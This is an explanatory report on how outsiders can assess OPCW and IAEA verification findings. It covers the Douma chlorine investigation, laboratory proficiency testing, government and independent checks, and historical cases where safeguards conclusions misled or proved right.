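- Both bleach and chlorine gas can attach up to three chlorine atoms to phenol, a common organic chemical, making trichlorophenol. Attaching a fourth, to make tetrachlorophenol, requires the more reactive gas. Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol in both buildings.
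- Chlorine gas is the only chemical that, by itself, produces both parts of the signature in conifer wood. Laboratories found both in wood from the basement of the first building and from the bed in the second. To imitate this, someone would have had to treat the wood with bleach and hydrochloric acid in separate stages, rinsing it in between. According to the chemist, few scientists knew about the signature at the time.

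The team also considered pesticides that can contain tetrachlorophenol as an impurity. But these consist mainly of a related chemical, pentachlorophenol, which the laboratories did not detect.

This evidence has weaknesses. In the first building, where people died, tetrachlorophenol was found only in a single piece of concrete, which someone outside the OPCW had collected the day after the attack. The team says it reconstructed who held the sample until a laboratory received it in July 2018, but it does not name those people. OPCW inspectors did collect all the conifer wood themselves, as well as the samples containing tetrachlorophenol from the second building. The report ranks the wood samples by how much chlorine had reached them, but its text does not give the measured amounts.

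Henderson's assessment received a detailed reply. Henderson had argued that a cylinder falling onto the first roof would have gone straight through it, whereas the real one stuck in the hole. But the calculation assumed that the helicopter had been flying at 500 metres or higher. A reader can check how much that assumption matters. Ignoring air resistance, an object that falls from height *h* lands at a speed of:

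v = √(2gh)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The table compares the results with the experts' findings.

| Height of fall | Speed without air resistance | Findings in the 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 18 m/s | Too slow to break through the second roof, which rules out a drop from the building next door |
| 140 m | 52 m/s | About the minimum height for breaking through the second roof, which took 50 to 60 m/s |
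| 175 m | 59 m/s | Matches the damage to the first roof, at an impact speed of about 55 m/s |
| 500 m | 99 m/s | Henderson's minimum height, from which the cylinder would have gone through the first roof |
| 1,000 m | 140 m/s | About 125 m/s after air resistance, enough to damage the bedroom floor of the second building as well |

Impact energy is proportional to the height of the fall, so a cylinder falling from 500 metres would hit the roof with nearly three times the energy of one falling from 175 metres. Henderson's result shows that the cylinder did not fall from 500 metres, but it does not rule out a drop from a lower height.

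The team criticised Henderson for not justifying the 500-metre minimum, but the leaked document was only an executive summary, so he may have justified it elsewhere. There was also some support for a high minimum. Russia said that Syrian helicopters never flew below 2,000 metres over towns because of ground fire, and the attribution team had itself suggested, in its first report on another attack, that flying at about 4,000 metres would reduce the risk by day. The team replied that the Douma attack happened after sunset, and that military analysts and pilots considered a height of up to 1,000 metres consistent with what these helicopters could do. This is plausible, but flight records would have been better evidence, and neither Syria nor Russia supplied any.

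Henderson also doubted that the second cylinder could have fitted through the hole in the roof with its valve intact. The hole was 166 cm long. The experts estimated that the cylinder and its metal frame shortened from 167.5 cm to about 150 cm on impact, as the fins bent and the end of the frame tore off. This answers the objection about size. The explanation for how the cylinder reached the bed, which was not directly under the hole, is less certain. The experts thought it could have turned over and bounced off the floor, but they described this only as possible.

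The explanation that someone placed the cylinders by hand also has serious problems. Each cylinder and frame weighed nearly 300 kg, and someone would have had to carry them up several flights of stairs in two buildings, during heavy shelling, without anyone recording it.

The team dealt less fully with the victims' symptoms. According to leaked minutes, toxicologists told OPCW staff at a June 2018 meeting that the symptoms did not match chlorine. In 2023 a toxicologist with no previous involvement studied anonymised accounts from 55 people and concluded that the symptoms fitted a rapid release of concentrated gas. Two computer models supported this, indicating that the gas would have reached lethal levels on the second floor within a minute. The team acknowledged that no single symptom was unique to chlorine. But the report's section on symptoms does not mention the 2018 meeting, so readers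 cannot tell why the two consultations reached such different conclusions.

### Can outsiders check the evidence?

The OPCW defends its findings mainly on the grounds that they rest on many independent sources that agree with one another, and that its methods are public. All member states can also read a classified annex, which contains the passages that the secretariat removed from the published version.

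Most of the visible redactions are names. Some protect very little, such as a Syrian brigadier-general's name that the secretariat blacked out and then printed two sentences later in the same paragraph. Protecting witnesses is a better reason for secrecy, especially since the team had reliable indications that medical staff and rescuers had faced threats.

The larger problem is that the report describes evidence without publishing it. Outsiders can follow the argument about tetrachlorophenol and repeat the simple calculation of impact speeds, but they do not have the laboratories' full results, the simulation files or the interview transcripts. This is tolerable for most of the physical evidence, because an independent chemist or engineer can at least check the reasoning for mistakes.

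It matters more for the question of who was responsible. The physical evidence points to a helicopter but doesn't show whose it was. According to the team, only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled the airspace over Douma that evening, and both flew the same type of helicopter in Syria. The team identified the Syrian air force mainly from flight observations, witnesses and satellite images. These indicated that five helicopters left Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:40, and that a Syrian squadron under the Tiger Forces was based there. But Russian forces were also at Dumayr. The team wrote only that it had received no "conclusive information" on the possibility that another air force had flown the helicopters over Douma.

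The conclusion is still the most reasonable one. The team had previously found that Syrian helicopters dropped similar cylinders on two other towns, and the critics' preferred alternative is that no helicopter was involved, rather than that a Russian one was. But outsiders are less able to check the flight observations than any other part of the case.

### What the longer report achieved

The 2023 report is 139 pages long, compared with two for Salisbury. The added detail let the team answer doubts by showing that Henderson's conclusion depended on an assumed height and that bleach would have left different traces. A two-page summary could have said only that the team had considered staging and rejected it. Anyone who still disagrees now has to dispute particular numbers and chemical reactions.

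The 2019 report was also long, with more than 60 pages of text and technical annexes, but it went wrong by leaving out an objection that the secretariat already knew about. As a result, the public first read Henderson's argument in a leak, with no reply. If the OPCW had published the objection and its answer together in 2019, the leak would have revealed much less.

Even a detailed report from the attribution team could not settle the complaint about suppressed dissent, because the team's task was to investigate the attack, not the OPCW's management. The report was also unlikely to persuade Russia, which considered the team illegitimate. It appeared almost five years after the attack, by which time many people had already decided whom to believe.

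### Since the change of government in Syria

In December 2024, after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell, medics from Douma told the news agency AFP that Assad's officials had pressured them into giving false testimony about the attack to international investigators. Their statements fit the 2023 team's account of threats against witnesses. They also weaken any argument that the attack was staged, insofar as the argument relies on what medical staff said while Assad was in power.

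The OPCW continues to report on Syria. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's online catalogue, *OPCW institutional documents*, lists the 157th progress report on eliminating Syria's chemical weapons, dated 26 October 2026, and a 5 October report on the decision that created the attribution team. It also lists a visit to Syria by the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, announced on 13 October.

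Access to Syria could help answer the questions the 2023 team left open. Flight logs from Dumayr might confirm which helicopters flew over Douma, and military records might show who gave the order. Witnesses who were afraid to speak under Assad may now be willing to. The cylinders are probably gone, so investigators will still have to judge the damage from samples, measurements and photographs.

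## How can outsiders judge a conclusion without the data?

Readers of the OPCW's report on Douma had to accept laboratory results and flight observations that they could not see. Outsiders cannot see the evidence behind most other OPCW and IAEA conclusions either. But they can learn something about who did the work and who checked it, and they can compare the conclusions with what governments and independent analysts have found.

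### Outside laboratories

If an agency analysed all its samples itself, it could make a mistake or falsify a result without anyone else noticing. Both agencies therefore use laboratories in their member states. The OPCW can also split the work between laboratories, as it did in the Ukrainian tear gas case of 2024. Ukraine handed over a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench. The OPCW reported that its laboratory prepared the samples and that two outside laboratories, working separately, both found the tear gas CS.

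Two matching results make a laboratory error unlikely, but they can't be used to determine what happened before the samples reached the OPCW. Ukraine had collected all three samples. The OPCW team relied on witnesses, Ukraine's custody records, and the time and location data in digital files to check where the samples came from.

The OPCW sends real samples only to "designated" laboratories, which need outside accreditation and have to keep passing its proficiency tests. In a test, each laboratory has to identify chemicals that another laboratory has added to a sample. *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024), written by the head of a Turkish designated laboratory, explains that participants also receive a control sample and a blank, which is the same material with nothing added. The blank helps them tell the added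 chemicals from those already in the soil or water.

For the test that ended in March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared samples containing seven chemicals, including thiodiglycol. A Spanish laboratory helped to evaluate the answers. The OPCW (2026) then published the results by name. Of the 25 regular participants, 12 received an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D. The table shows some of these results.

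| Laboratory | Chemicals reported | Chemicals with enough supporting data | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Chemical Research Laboratory, Iran | 7 | 7 | A |
| Porton Down, United Kingdom | 7 | 7 | A |
| Lawrence Livermore, United States | 7 | 7 | A |
| Two Russian laboratories (each) | 7 | 7 | A |
| Brazilian Navy laboratory | 7 | 6 | B |
| Department of Chemistry, Malaysia | 7 | 4 | C |
| Hungarian Defence Force laboratory | 7 | 0 | D |

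The Hungarian laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got the lowest grade because its data did not prove that any of them was there. The test therefore measures whether a laboratory can convince others of its answer, which is the skill that matters in a disputed case.

Rival governments also help run the tests. For a 2026 test on biomedical samples, such as blood and urine, the OPCW (2025) chose a British defence laboratory to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory to help evaluate the results. Neither government could easily rig such a test without the other noticing.

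A laboratory needs three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests to keep its designation in good standing. A laboratory that falls short can be suspended or lose its designation, and either way it receives no more real samples. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, four of which were suspended. Judging by the published grades, the four were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania.

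Outsiders can therefore find out more about the laboratories than about the inspections they support. But the OPCW does not reveal which laboratories worked on which case, as it explains on its web page *Designated Laboratories*. This protects the laboratories from pressure, and readers still know that each had recently passed its tests. However, outsiders cannot check whether, for example, one of the laboratories belonged to the government making the accusation.

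A good grade also has limits as evidence. In November 2025 the Russian Federation (2025) accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals against Russian-held regions and cited tests by an OPCW-certified laboratory. Both of Russia's designated laboratories have excellent grades, so there is little reason to doubt that they can identify a chemical. But their grades are not evidence of where Russian officials found the samples or who used the chemical.

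The IAEA has a similar network for nuclear samples. When *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* was published, the agency's own laboratory analysed nearly all the samples of nuclear material but had capacity for no more than 20% of the environmental samples, the wipes that can reveal undeclared work. Outside laboratories analysed the rest, so the agency depended on them most for environmental samples. According to *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, a Savannah River National Laboratory (SRNL) web page, the network has 26 laboratories in 14 countries, and seven of the laboratories are American. A government that distrusts the United States could reasonably want to know that other countries' laboratories had analysed the same sample.

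### Advisers and auditors

Both agencies have standing groups of outside experts. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board advises the Director-General on topics such as new nerve agents and laboratory automation, and the OPCW issues reports of the Board's meetings. In 2024 the Board recommended setting up a working group on AI, and the Director-General agreed. Another of the Board's groups met three times that year to study chemical forensics, which includes methods for tracing where a chemical came from.

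This advice can improve the methods behind a finding, and other scientists can read it and disagree. But the Board's job is to advise on science and technology, not to review the secretariat's conclusion in a particular case.

The IAEA's counterpart is the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, whose members advise the Director General. In *IAEA Safeguards*, a study for Sweden's nuclear regulator, Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019) considered changing the group's role as one way to strengthen support for the agency's authority. They judged that this would be harder than their other proposals on the subject, which mostly involved more openness and consultation.

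Auditors check whether staff follow the agency's own procedures. In 2024 the OPCW's internal oversight office audited its quality system four times and made four findings. The Dutch national accreditation body also spent two days assessing the OPCW's laboratory work. It found one minor fault, incorrect cross-references in a quality manual, and the OPCW corrected it.

An auditor who notices a wrong cross-reference would probably notice a missing custody record too. But a team can follow every procedure and still draw the wrong conclusion from its data, and this kind of audit is not designed to catch that. Audits also depend on managers to act on their recommendations. The OPCW reported that it had implemented 66.4% of the audit and evaluation recommendations from the previous five years. That figure covers the whole organisation, so the rate for verification alone may be different.

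### Governments with their own intelligence

Some governments can check an agency's work against their own intelligence. The United States does this for the Chemical Weapons Convention every year, because the Senate made it a condition of ratifying the treaty in 1997. The State Department writes a classified and an unclassified report for Congress. It has to certify which countries are complying, explain its concerns about the others, and describe what the United States has done in response.

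The edition of April 2019, the U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2019), shows how far a government's verdict can go beyond the facts available to the OPCW:

| Subject | Facts available to the OPCW | American verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Salisbury | The nerve agent was the one that Britain had identified | Russia used it, and still had an undeclared chemical weapons programme |
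| Russia's stockpile | Russia had finished destroying its main declared stockpile in September 2017 | Russia had not declared all its weapons and facilities |
| Mustard-gas munitions found in Libya | Libya declared 517 artillery shells and eight bombs, but not where they came from | Iran had supplied them in 1987 and broke the convention by not declaring this |

The public evidence for these verdicts varies. In Iran's case, the State Department printed photographs of the shells, with Persian markings on their cases, and Iranian advertisements for sprays containing an irritant that Iran had not declared. Readers can judge this material for themselves. For its claim that Russia had hidden part of its stockpile, the department cited "existing information" and the attack in Salisbury. It said that the classified version contained more.

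An outsider who turns to the American report therefore has to rely on another set of confidential evidence. The U.S. Department of State (2025) relies on the intelligence agencies for the facts in its wider yearly report on arms control treaties, and the Director of National Intelligence must concur with it. This is a useful check inside the government, but everyone involved works for the same president.

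The American verdicts still have some value, because American intelligence agencies have sources that the OPCW does not. When the United States and the OPCW agree, each supports the other's conclusion, as long as neither relied on the other's evidence. But the United States is not neutral about Iran or Russia, so a reader should give its accusations less weight when it does not show the evidence.

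Outsiders can conclude even less from a country's absence from the report, because the law requires certification only for countries in the intelligence agencies' monitoring strategy. A country could be missing because US officials didn't consider it a priority. The named countries also change. The 2019 report found Iran, Russia and Syria in breach, and the 2022 report on arms control treaties added Myanmar, according to *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022).

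Governments' speeches can also go beyond the OPCW's findings. In July 2025 the United States (2025) told the Executive Council that the OPCW had repeatedly confirmed chemical agents in munitions from the front lines in Ukraine. It then called Russia's use of chemical munitions a clear violation. The OPCW's laboratory results for the 2024 incident identified the chemical but not who had used it.

The convention allows challenge inspections to test such accusations, but the United States prefers to try diplomacy first. Yet when it certified in November 2018 that Iran was violating the convention, the two countries had not discussed the subject since 2004. Without a challenge inspection, OPCW inspectors could not test the American claims.

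### Independent analysts

Anyone can buy commercial satellite images, and a few research groups specialise in reading them. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a private group in Washington, published images of an enrichment site at Natanz in Iran that IAEA inspectors had not yet visited. Analysts can study a site without a government's consent, and other people can buy the same image and dispute the analysts' reading of it.

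Images show only the outside of a building, so analysts depend on the agency's reports for quantities of uranium. They can do less when those reports become vague.

This was the institute's complaint in June 2026. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026), published the day before the Board officially released the main report, it wrote that the IAEA's account "lacks sufficient information". It gave several examples:

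- Grossi had told journalists more about where the enriched uranium might be than the IAEA told its member governments in the report.
- The IAEA named the tunnels at Isfahan as a storage place, but did not discuss other places where uranium might be buried, including Fordow and a tunnel site near Natanz.
- It listed the declared sites "affected by the attacks" without describing the damage, although much of this was already public.
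- It did not describe the state of known centrifuge factories, or of bombed sites connected with nuclear weapons work.

The institute wanted the Board to tell the secretariat to include more, especially about any attempt to recover uranium or equipment from the ruins.

Lack of access explains part of the problem. The IAEA had stopped all its fieldwork in Iran in February, and inspectors can report little about a tunnel they cannot enter (IAEA, 2026). The agency may also be reluctant to put guesses about where bomb-grade material is in an official document while Iran could be attacked again. But neither reason explains why it would leave out damage that anyone can see in a satellite image, or why governments should learn less from a restricted report than from an interview.

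One of the critics, Andrea Stricker, works for FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line towards the Iranian government. That is a reason to be careful with the institute's guesses about what Iran is doing, but it matters less for a complaint about missing information, which anyone with the IAEA's report can check.

### How much should "no indication" reassure a reader?

All these substitutes work best when someone has found something, such as a nerve agent or a damaged building, but most of the IAEA's yearly conclusions rest on finding nothing. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the inspectors would have been to find a violation if there had been one.

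Suppose that there is a 2% chance that a country has a hidden weapons programme, and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Call the 2% *p*, and call the chance that inspectors would detect a real programme *d*. If they report no indication, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance of a programme:

P(programme | no indication) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

It is easier to see what this means with 1,000 imaginary countries, 20 of which have a hidden programme:

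| Chance of detection | Programmes found | Countries with "no indication" | Hidden programmes among them | Remaining chance for each country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 982 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10 | 990 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2 | 998 | 18 | 1.8% |

The inspectors' report halves the risk if the chance of detection is 50%, but barely changes it if the chance is 10%. As with the three plutonium plants, the published sentence could be the same in every row of the table, and readers can rarely tell which row applies.

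Repeating a weak check can help. If inspectors had an independent 10% chance of detecting a hidden programme each year, ten years without any indication would lower the estimated risk of one from 2% to about 0.7%. But inspectors may miss a programme for the same reason every year, perhaps because they never visit the right site, and then ten years of such reports should lower the estimate little more than one year does.

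The starting estimate also matters. A reader who found an American accusation convincing might begin at 20% instead of 2%. If a check with a 10% chance of detection then finds nothing, that reader should still put the risk at about 18%. Two governments can therefore read the same conclusion and reasonably disagree about whether to worry.

### Heinonen's criticism

The IAEA used to give its member governments a rough guide to how thorough its checks had been. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017) compares the restricted Safeguards Implementation Reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015 and shows how that guide disappeared. Olli Heinonen had headed the IAEA's safeguards department and was by then at FDD, which published the paper.

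In 2000 the IAEA secretariat measured its inspections at each facility against two goals. The quantity goal covered the checks needed to conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity of material over an accounting period, usually a year. The timeliness goal covered the more frequent checks needed to rule out a sudden diversion. If inspectors fully met the quantity goal and completed the other required checks, the IAEA was highly confident that nobody had diverted a significant quantity during the period.

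The report for 2010 combined the goals into a single count of facilities where inspectors had met their objectives. The table adds up the figures Heinonen reproduced for different groups of states.

| Type of facility | Quantity goal fully attained, 2000 | Objectives met, 2010 | Figures for 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 158 of 182 | 178 of 194 | None |
| Reprocessing plants | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 | None |
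| Enrichment plants | 6 of 9 | 11 of 14 | None |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication plants | 34 of 38 | 41 of 52 | None |
| Other facilities | 109 of 119 | 218 of 235 | None |

The table shows that governments lost information about the results of inspections. In 2000 they could see that the IAEA had missed its quantity goal at three of nine enrichment plants, which are among the most sensitive facilities it inspects. By 2015 they could still see how many inspections took place at each type of plant, but not how often these achieved their purpose. The table does not show whether inspections improved, because the measures for 2000 and 2010 are different.

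A missed goal was not evidence of diversion, but the secretariat had to find out why it had happened, ask the state to correct the problem, and consider whether it could still draw its conclusion. The report for 2000 explained these failures case by case while keeping the names of the plant and the country confidential.

Heinonen accepted that some of the change came from the move to integrated safeguards, and that a report could reasonably develop with the system. But the IAEA's guidelines still required inspectors to meet minimum quantity and timeliness goals, so the secretariat should have had results to report. Without those results, Heinonen argued, governments could not easily connect the inspectors' work, or the problems they encountered, with the final conclusion.

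This criticism is largely right. A rate of goal attainment doesn't measure the probability of detection, and a high rate would mean little if the goals were too easy. But the rate was still the best evidence governments had about whether the IAEA had done the checks it considered necessary. Counts of inspections are a poor replacement, because the count can be high even if inspectors visit the wrong buildings.

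The IAEA does not seem to have replied to Heinonen in public. The restricted report for 2019 still included counts of problems such as closed-off areas, but governments cannot tell from those counts how much each problem reduced the chance of finding a violation.

The IAEA's revised method for planning inspections, with its detection targets, is the closest thing to an answer. The agency has explained the method informally to 25 members of the Board and to other interested governments. These explanations help the governments understand how the secretariat sets its targets, but not how often it meets them.

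With the new targets, the secretariat could resume the old kind of reporting. Each year it could tell the Board what share of its targets it had met worldwide, perhaps with separate figures for enrichment and reprocessing, and explain the failures without naming countries. Governments would still have to trust the secretariat to set demanding targets, since its own staff write and approve them.

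## When have published conclusions been wrong?

Outsiders can also judge the agencies by comparing their old conclusions with later evidence. Some conclusions were false assurances, meaning that an agency reported no problem when a violation existed. At least once, an agency was right and powerful governments refused to believe it. Other statements were accurate about what a state had declared but misled people who thought they covered everything the state had.

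A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the places it lists. To check completeness, they have to look for anything it omits, which could be anywhere in the country. The IAEA said in its report for 2019 that it tries to confirm both.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972, and in the 1980s inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel and found it where it should be. At that time the IAEA drew one collective conclusion for all states. It concluded, without singling out Iraq, that the nuclear material under safeguards had remained in peaceful activities or was otherwise adequately accounted for.

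After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons programme and let IAEA inspectors go anywhere in the country. Within months they uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Iraq had relied mainly on calutrons, electromagnetic machines of a type the United States used in the Second World War, and was also developing centrifuges. Some of this work was done at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had not entered. Iraqi scientists had also separated a few grams of plutonium there. In July 1991 the Board of Governors found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement.

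The published sentence was almost literally true, since nearly all the declared material was in place, but it falsely reassured readers. The main cause was lack of access. Inspectors went to agreed points in declared buildings, and the agency had not used its right to ask for a special inspection elsewhere.

Secrecy mattered less, because the weakness of the inspections was already public. Roger Richter, an American inspector, resigned in 1981 and told a US Senate committee that the inspections at Tuwaitha could miss secret plutonium production. Western intelligence agencies, which had sources that the IAEA lacked, also failed to recognise the scale of the calutron programme.

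Iraq nearly made even the narrow conclusion false. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to make a bomb from highly enriched reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The fuel was still there when inspectors came in November, and the war stopped the work soon afterwards. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

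### The reforms

The IAEA's reforms after 1991 were mostly about whether states' declarations were complete. In February 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could request special inspections at undeclared places. The Board also asked states to submit the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it. Under the old rule, they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

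In 1993 the IAEA secretariat began Programme 93+2, which was planned to take two years. The programme made environmental sampling a routine tool and led to the additional protocol of 1997.

The changes had other causes besides Iraq. Rosenthal and colleagues also discuss South Africa and North Korea as background. In 1992 the agency analyzed North Korean plutonium and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Inspectors had therefore caught an incomplete declaration within months of receiving it, but North Korea refused the special inspection the agency then requested.

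Additional protocols are voluntary, and the countries that had caused the most concern were slow to adopt them. Iraq's came into force only in October 2012. Iran signed one in December 2003 but has never ratified it and has applied it only for limited periods.

### Hidden nuclear work in Iran, Libya and South Korea

In February 1992 IAEA officials toured several sites in Iran at the government's invitation and reported that what they had seen was consistent with peaceful use. Iran had imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991 without telling the agency. The agency raised no alarm about Iran in its yearly conclusions over the next decade.

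In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw about 160 centrifuges already installed.

Iran broke its safeguards agreement by failing to report the imported uranium and some of its experiments with nuclear material. Building the plant in secret did not in itself break the agreement, because Iran still followed the old 180-day rule. By November 2003 the IAEA had traced the centrifuge programme back 18 years and established that Iran had separated a small amount of plutonium.

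ElBaradei's report that month also said there was "no evidence" so far that the hidden work was related to a weapons programme, but added that, given Iran's past concealment, it would take time to conclude that its nuclear programme was peaceful. American officials said publicly that they found the "no evidence" statement impossible to believe. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that, before the end of 2003, Iran had made a coordinated effort on activities relevant to building a nuclear explosive device. The 2003 statement may have fairly described the evidence at the time, but it was easy to mistake for a judgement that Iran had no weapons programme.

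Libya also had a secret programme that the IAEA had not found. Libya admitted in December 2003 that it had been trying to build nuclear weapons, after talks with the United Kingdom and the United States and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. It had bought much of the equipment from Khan's network.

South Korea's case was much smaller. Its additional protocol came into force on 19 February 2004 and required it to report on more of its nuclear research. In August, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a government institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%. It also acknowledged that researchers had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982. The plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, far too little for ordinary accounting to detect.

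ElBaradei said that South Korea's failure to report the work was a matter of serious concern, but he found no sign that the experiments had continued. The Board did not refer the case to the Security Council. South Korea was later among the 69 states that received the broader conclusion for 2019.

These errors happened partly because governments hid the work and partly because the IAEA lacked access. The agency's own confidentiality was not a cause, because the agency could not have published evidence of experiments it did not know about.

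### The IAEA was right about Iraq in 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. The American and British governments believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They pointed to its attempts to buy aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges, and to reports that it had sought uranium from Africa.

On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. He also gave the reasoning in public, saying that the evidence suggested Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for rockets and that documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were not authentic.

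Nine days later the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and argued that the IAEA had repeatedly missed or underestimated what Iraq was doing. The invasion began that week. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country with access to captured documents and officials. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it.

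The IAEA's wording on Iraq in 2003 was similar to the "no indication" in its yearly conclusions, but it was based on far more thorough inspections than those conclusions are. Inspectors could visit any site, and they knew Iraq's scientists and equipment well because the agency had dismantled the old programme in the 1990s. A new enrichment plant would have been hard to hide.

Publishing the reasons did not persuade governments that trusted their own intelligence more. Cheney's argument also shows that an agency's earlier false assurance can damage its credibility when it is later right. But because the IAEA had published its reasons, anyone could later compare what ElBaradei had said about the tubes and the Niger documents with what investigators found.

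### Why Libya lost the broader conclusion

Libya lost the broader conclusion for 2019 because of the unverified material that the IAEA mentioned in a footnote to its restricted report. The agency did not accuse Libya of hiding anything. It called the problem a "continued inability", which suggests that the problem began before 2019, yet Libya had received the broader conclusion for 2018. The agency said it was working with the government to restore the broader conclusion.

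The agency made this change because it lacked access in Libya, which was divided by civil war, and so no longer had enough evidence to repeat its earlier conclusions. The change did not mean that those conclusions had been false.

Later events support the agency's caution. In March 2023 inspectors reached a Libyan site outside the government's control and found about 2.5 tonnes of uranium concentrate missing. This material would need much more processing before anyone could use it in a weapon, and most of it soon turned up nearby. The IAEA did not name the site, so outsiders cannot be sure it was the one in the 2019 report.

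For the same year, the IAEA concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. Two paragraphs earlier, it had repeated its assessment of the undeclared reactor at Dair Alzour, which Israel bombed in 2007. The two statements are compatible because the conclusion covered only declared material. Inspectors had checked a small research reactor near Damascus and one other location, and found nothing wrong with that material. But a reader who saw only the conclusion would get a misleading picture of Syria's record.

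### Libya's hidden chemical weapons

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, chemicals for making more, and over 3,500 unfilled bombs. The OPCW verified the declared stocks and began overseeing their destruction.

Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, and that November its successors told the OPCW that they had found more chemical weapons. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012, including the mustard-gas munitions that the United States later traced to Iran. By early 2014, the OPCW had verified the destruction of Libya's remaining mustard agent, including the newly declared weapons.

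The OPCW's earlier statements about Libya were true only of what Libya had declared. Its inspectors had no routine right to search undeclared military depots, and no government asked for a challenge inspection. The OPCW's confidentiality rules probably did not cause the failure, because other member governments were entitled to see Libya's declaration and none publicly said it was incomplete.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

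Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships carried abroad for destruction. In July 2014, US Secretary of State John Kerry said on television that a deal had got 100 percent of the chemical weapons out.

The OPCW was more careful. In 2014 it set up a team to investigate gaps in Syria's declaration, and it has reported ever since that the declaration is not accurate and complete. By the end of 2023 Syria had amended the declaration 19 times, according to the OPCW. The amendments added a weapons factory, four research facilities, work on five more chemical warfare agents and many munitions. Syria had made a 20th amendment by October 2024, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights.

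The new authorities that took power in December 2024 have given inspectors much better access. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) gives this count for late May:

| Subject | Number |
|---|---|
| Locations that Syria had declared | 26 |
| Other locations that may have had a role in the programme | Over 100 |
| Locations the secretariat had visited since March 2025 | More than 20 |
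| Visited locations that Syria may have to declare | At least 4 |
| Questions about the declaration since 2014 | 26 |
| Questions still open | 19 |

The figure of over 100 locations comes from information available to the secretariat. Inspectors had visited only a fraction of them, so it is not a count of confirmed weapons sites. The 19 open questions, however, concern potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

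Inspectors have already found two chemical warfare agents in samples from corroded, buried barrels, though the OPCW did not name the agents in its public report. In May 2026 a team visiting undeclared sites found dozens of munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the same type as those used at Ghouta, according to a Security Council briefing summarised in the United Nations' *10164th Meeting (AM)*. Syria had therefore left weapons of this type out of the declaration it made because of the Ghouta attack.

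Syria then declared 42 of the aerial bombs, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August. In a November speech, Sabrina Dallafior called this the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. Earlier that month, inspectors had also identified equipment that they believed was connected with making or using chemical weapons.

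The OPCW's main warning was therefore right. As SNHR pointed out, outsiders already knew that Syria had not declared everything, and the discoveries of 2026 provided material confirmation. They did not convince Russia, which questioned at the Security Council how quickly the OPCW appeared to be assigning blame and said that the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

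The Assad government's concealment and its control over access caused the long delay. Publishing the warnings every month did not force the government to open its sites. In 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open questions. Syria did not do so. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of its rights, including its vote, but Syria still did not make a full declaration.

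Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported in July that the OPCW had restored these rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances". In November 2025 the members had allowed the Council to restore the rights on the basis of progress, so the decision was not a finding that Syria's declaration was complete. As of late May, Syria had not completed any of the steps originally required.

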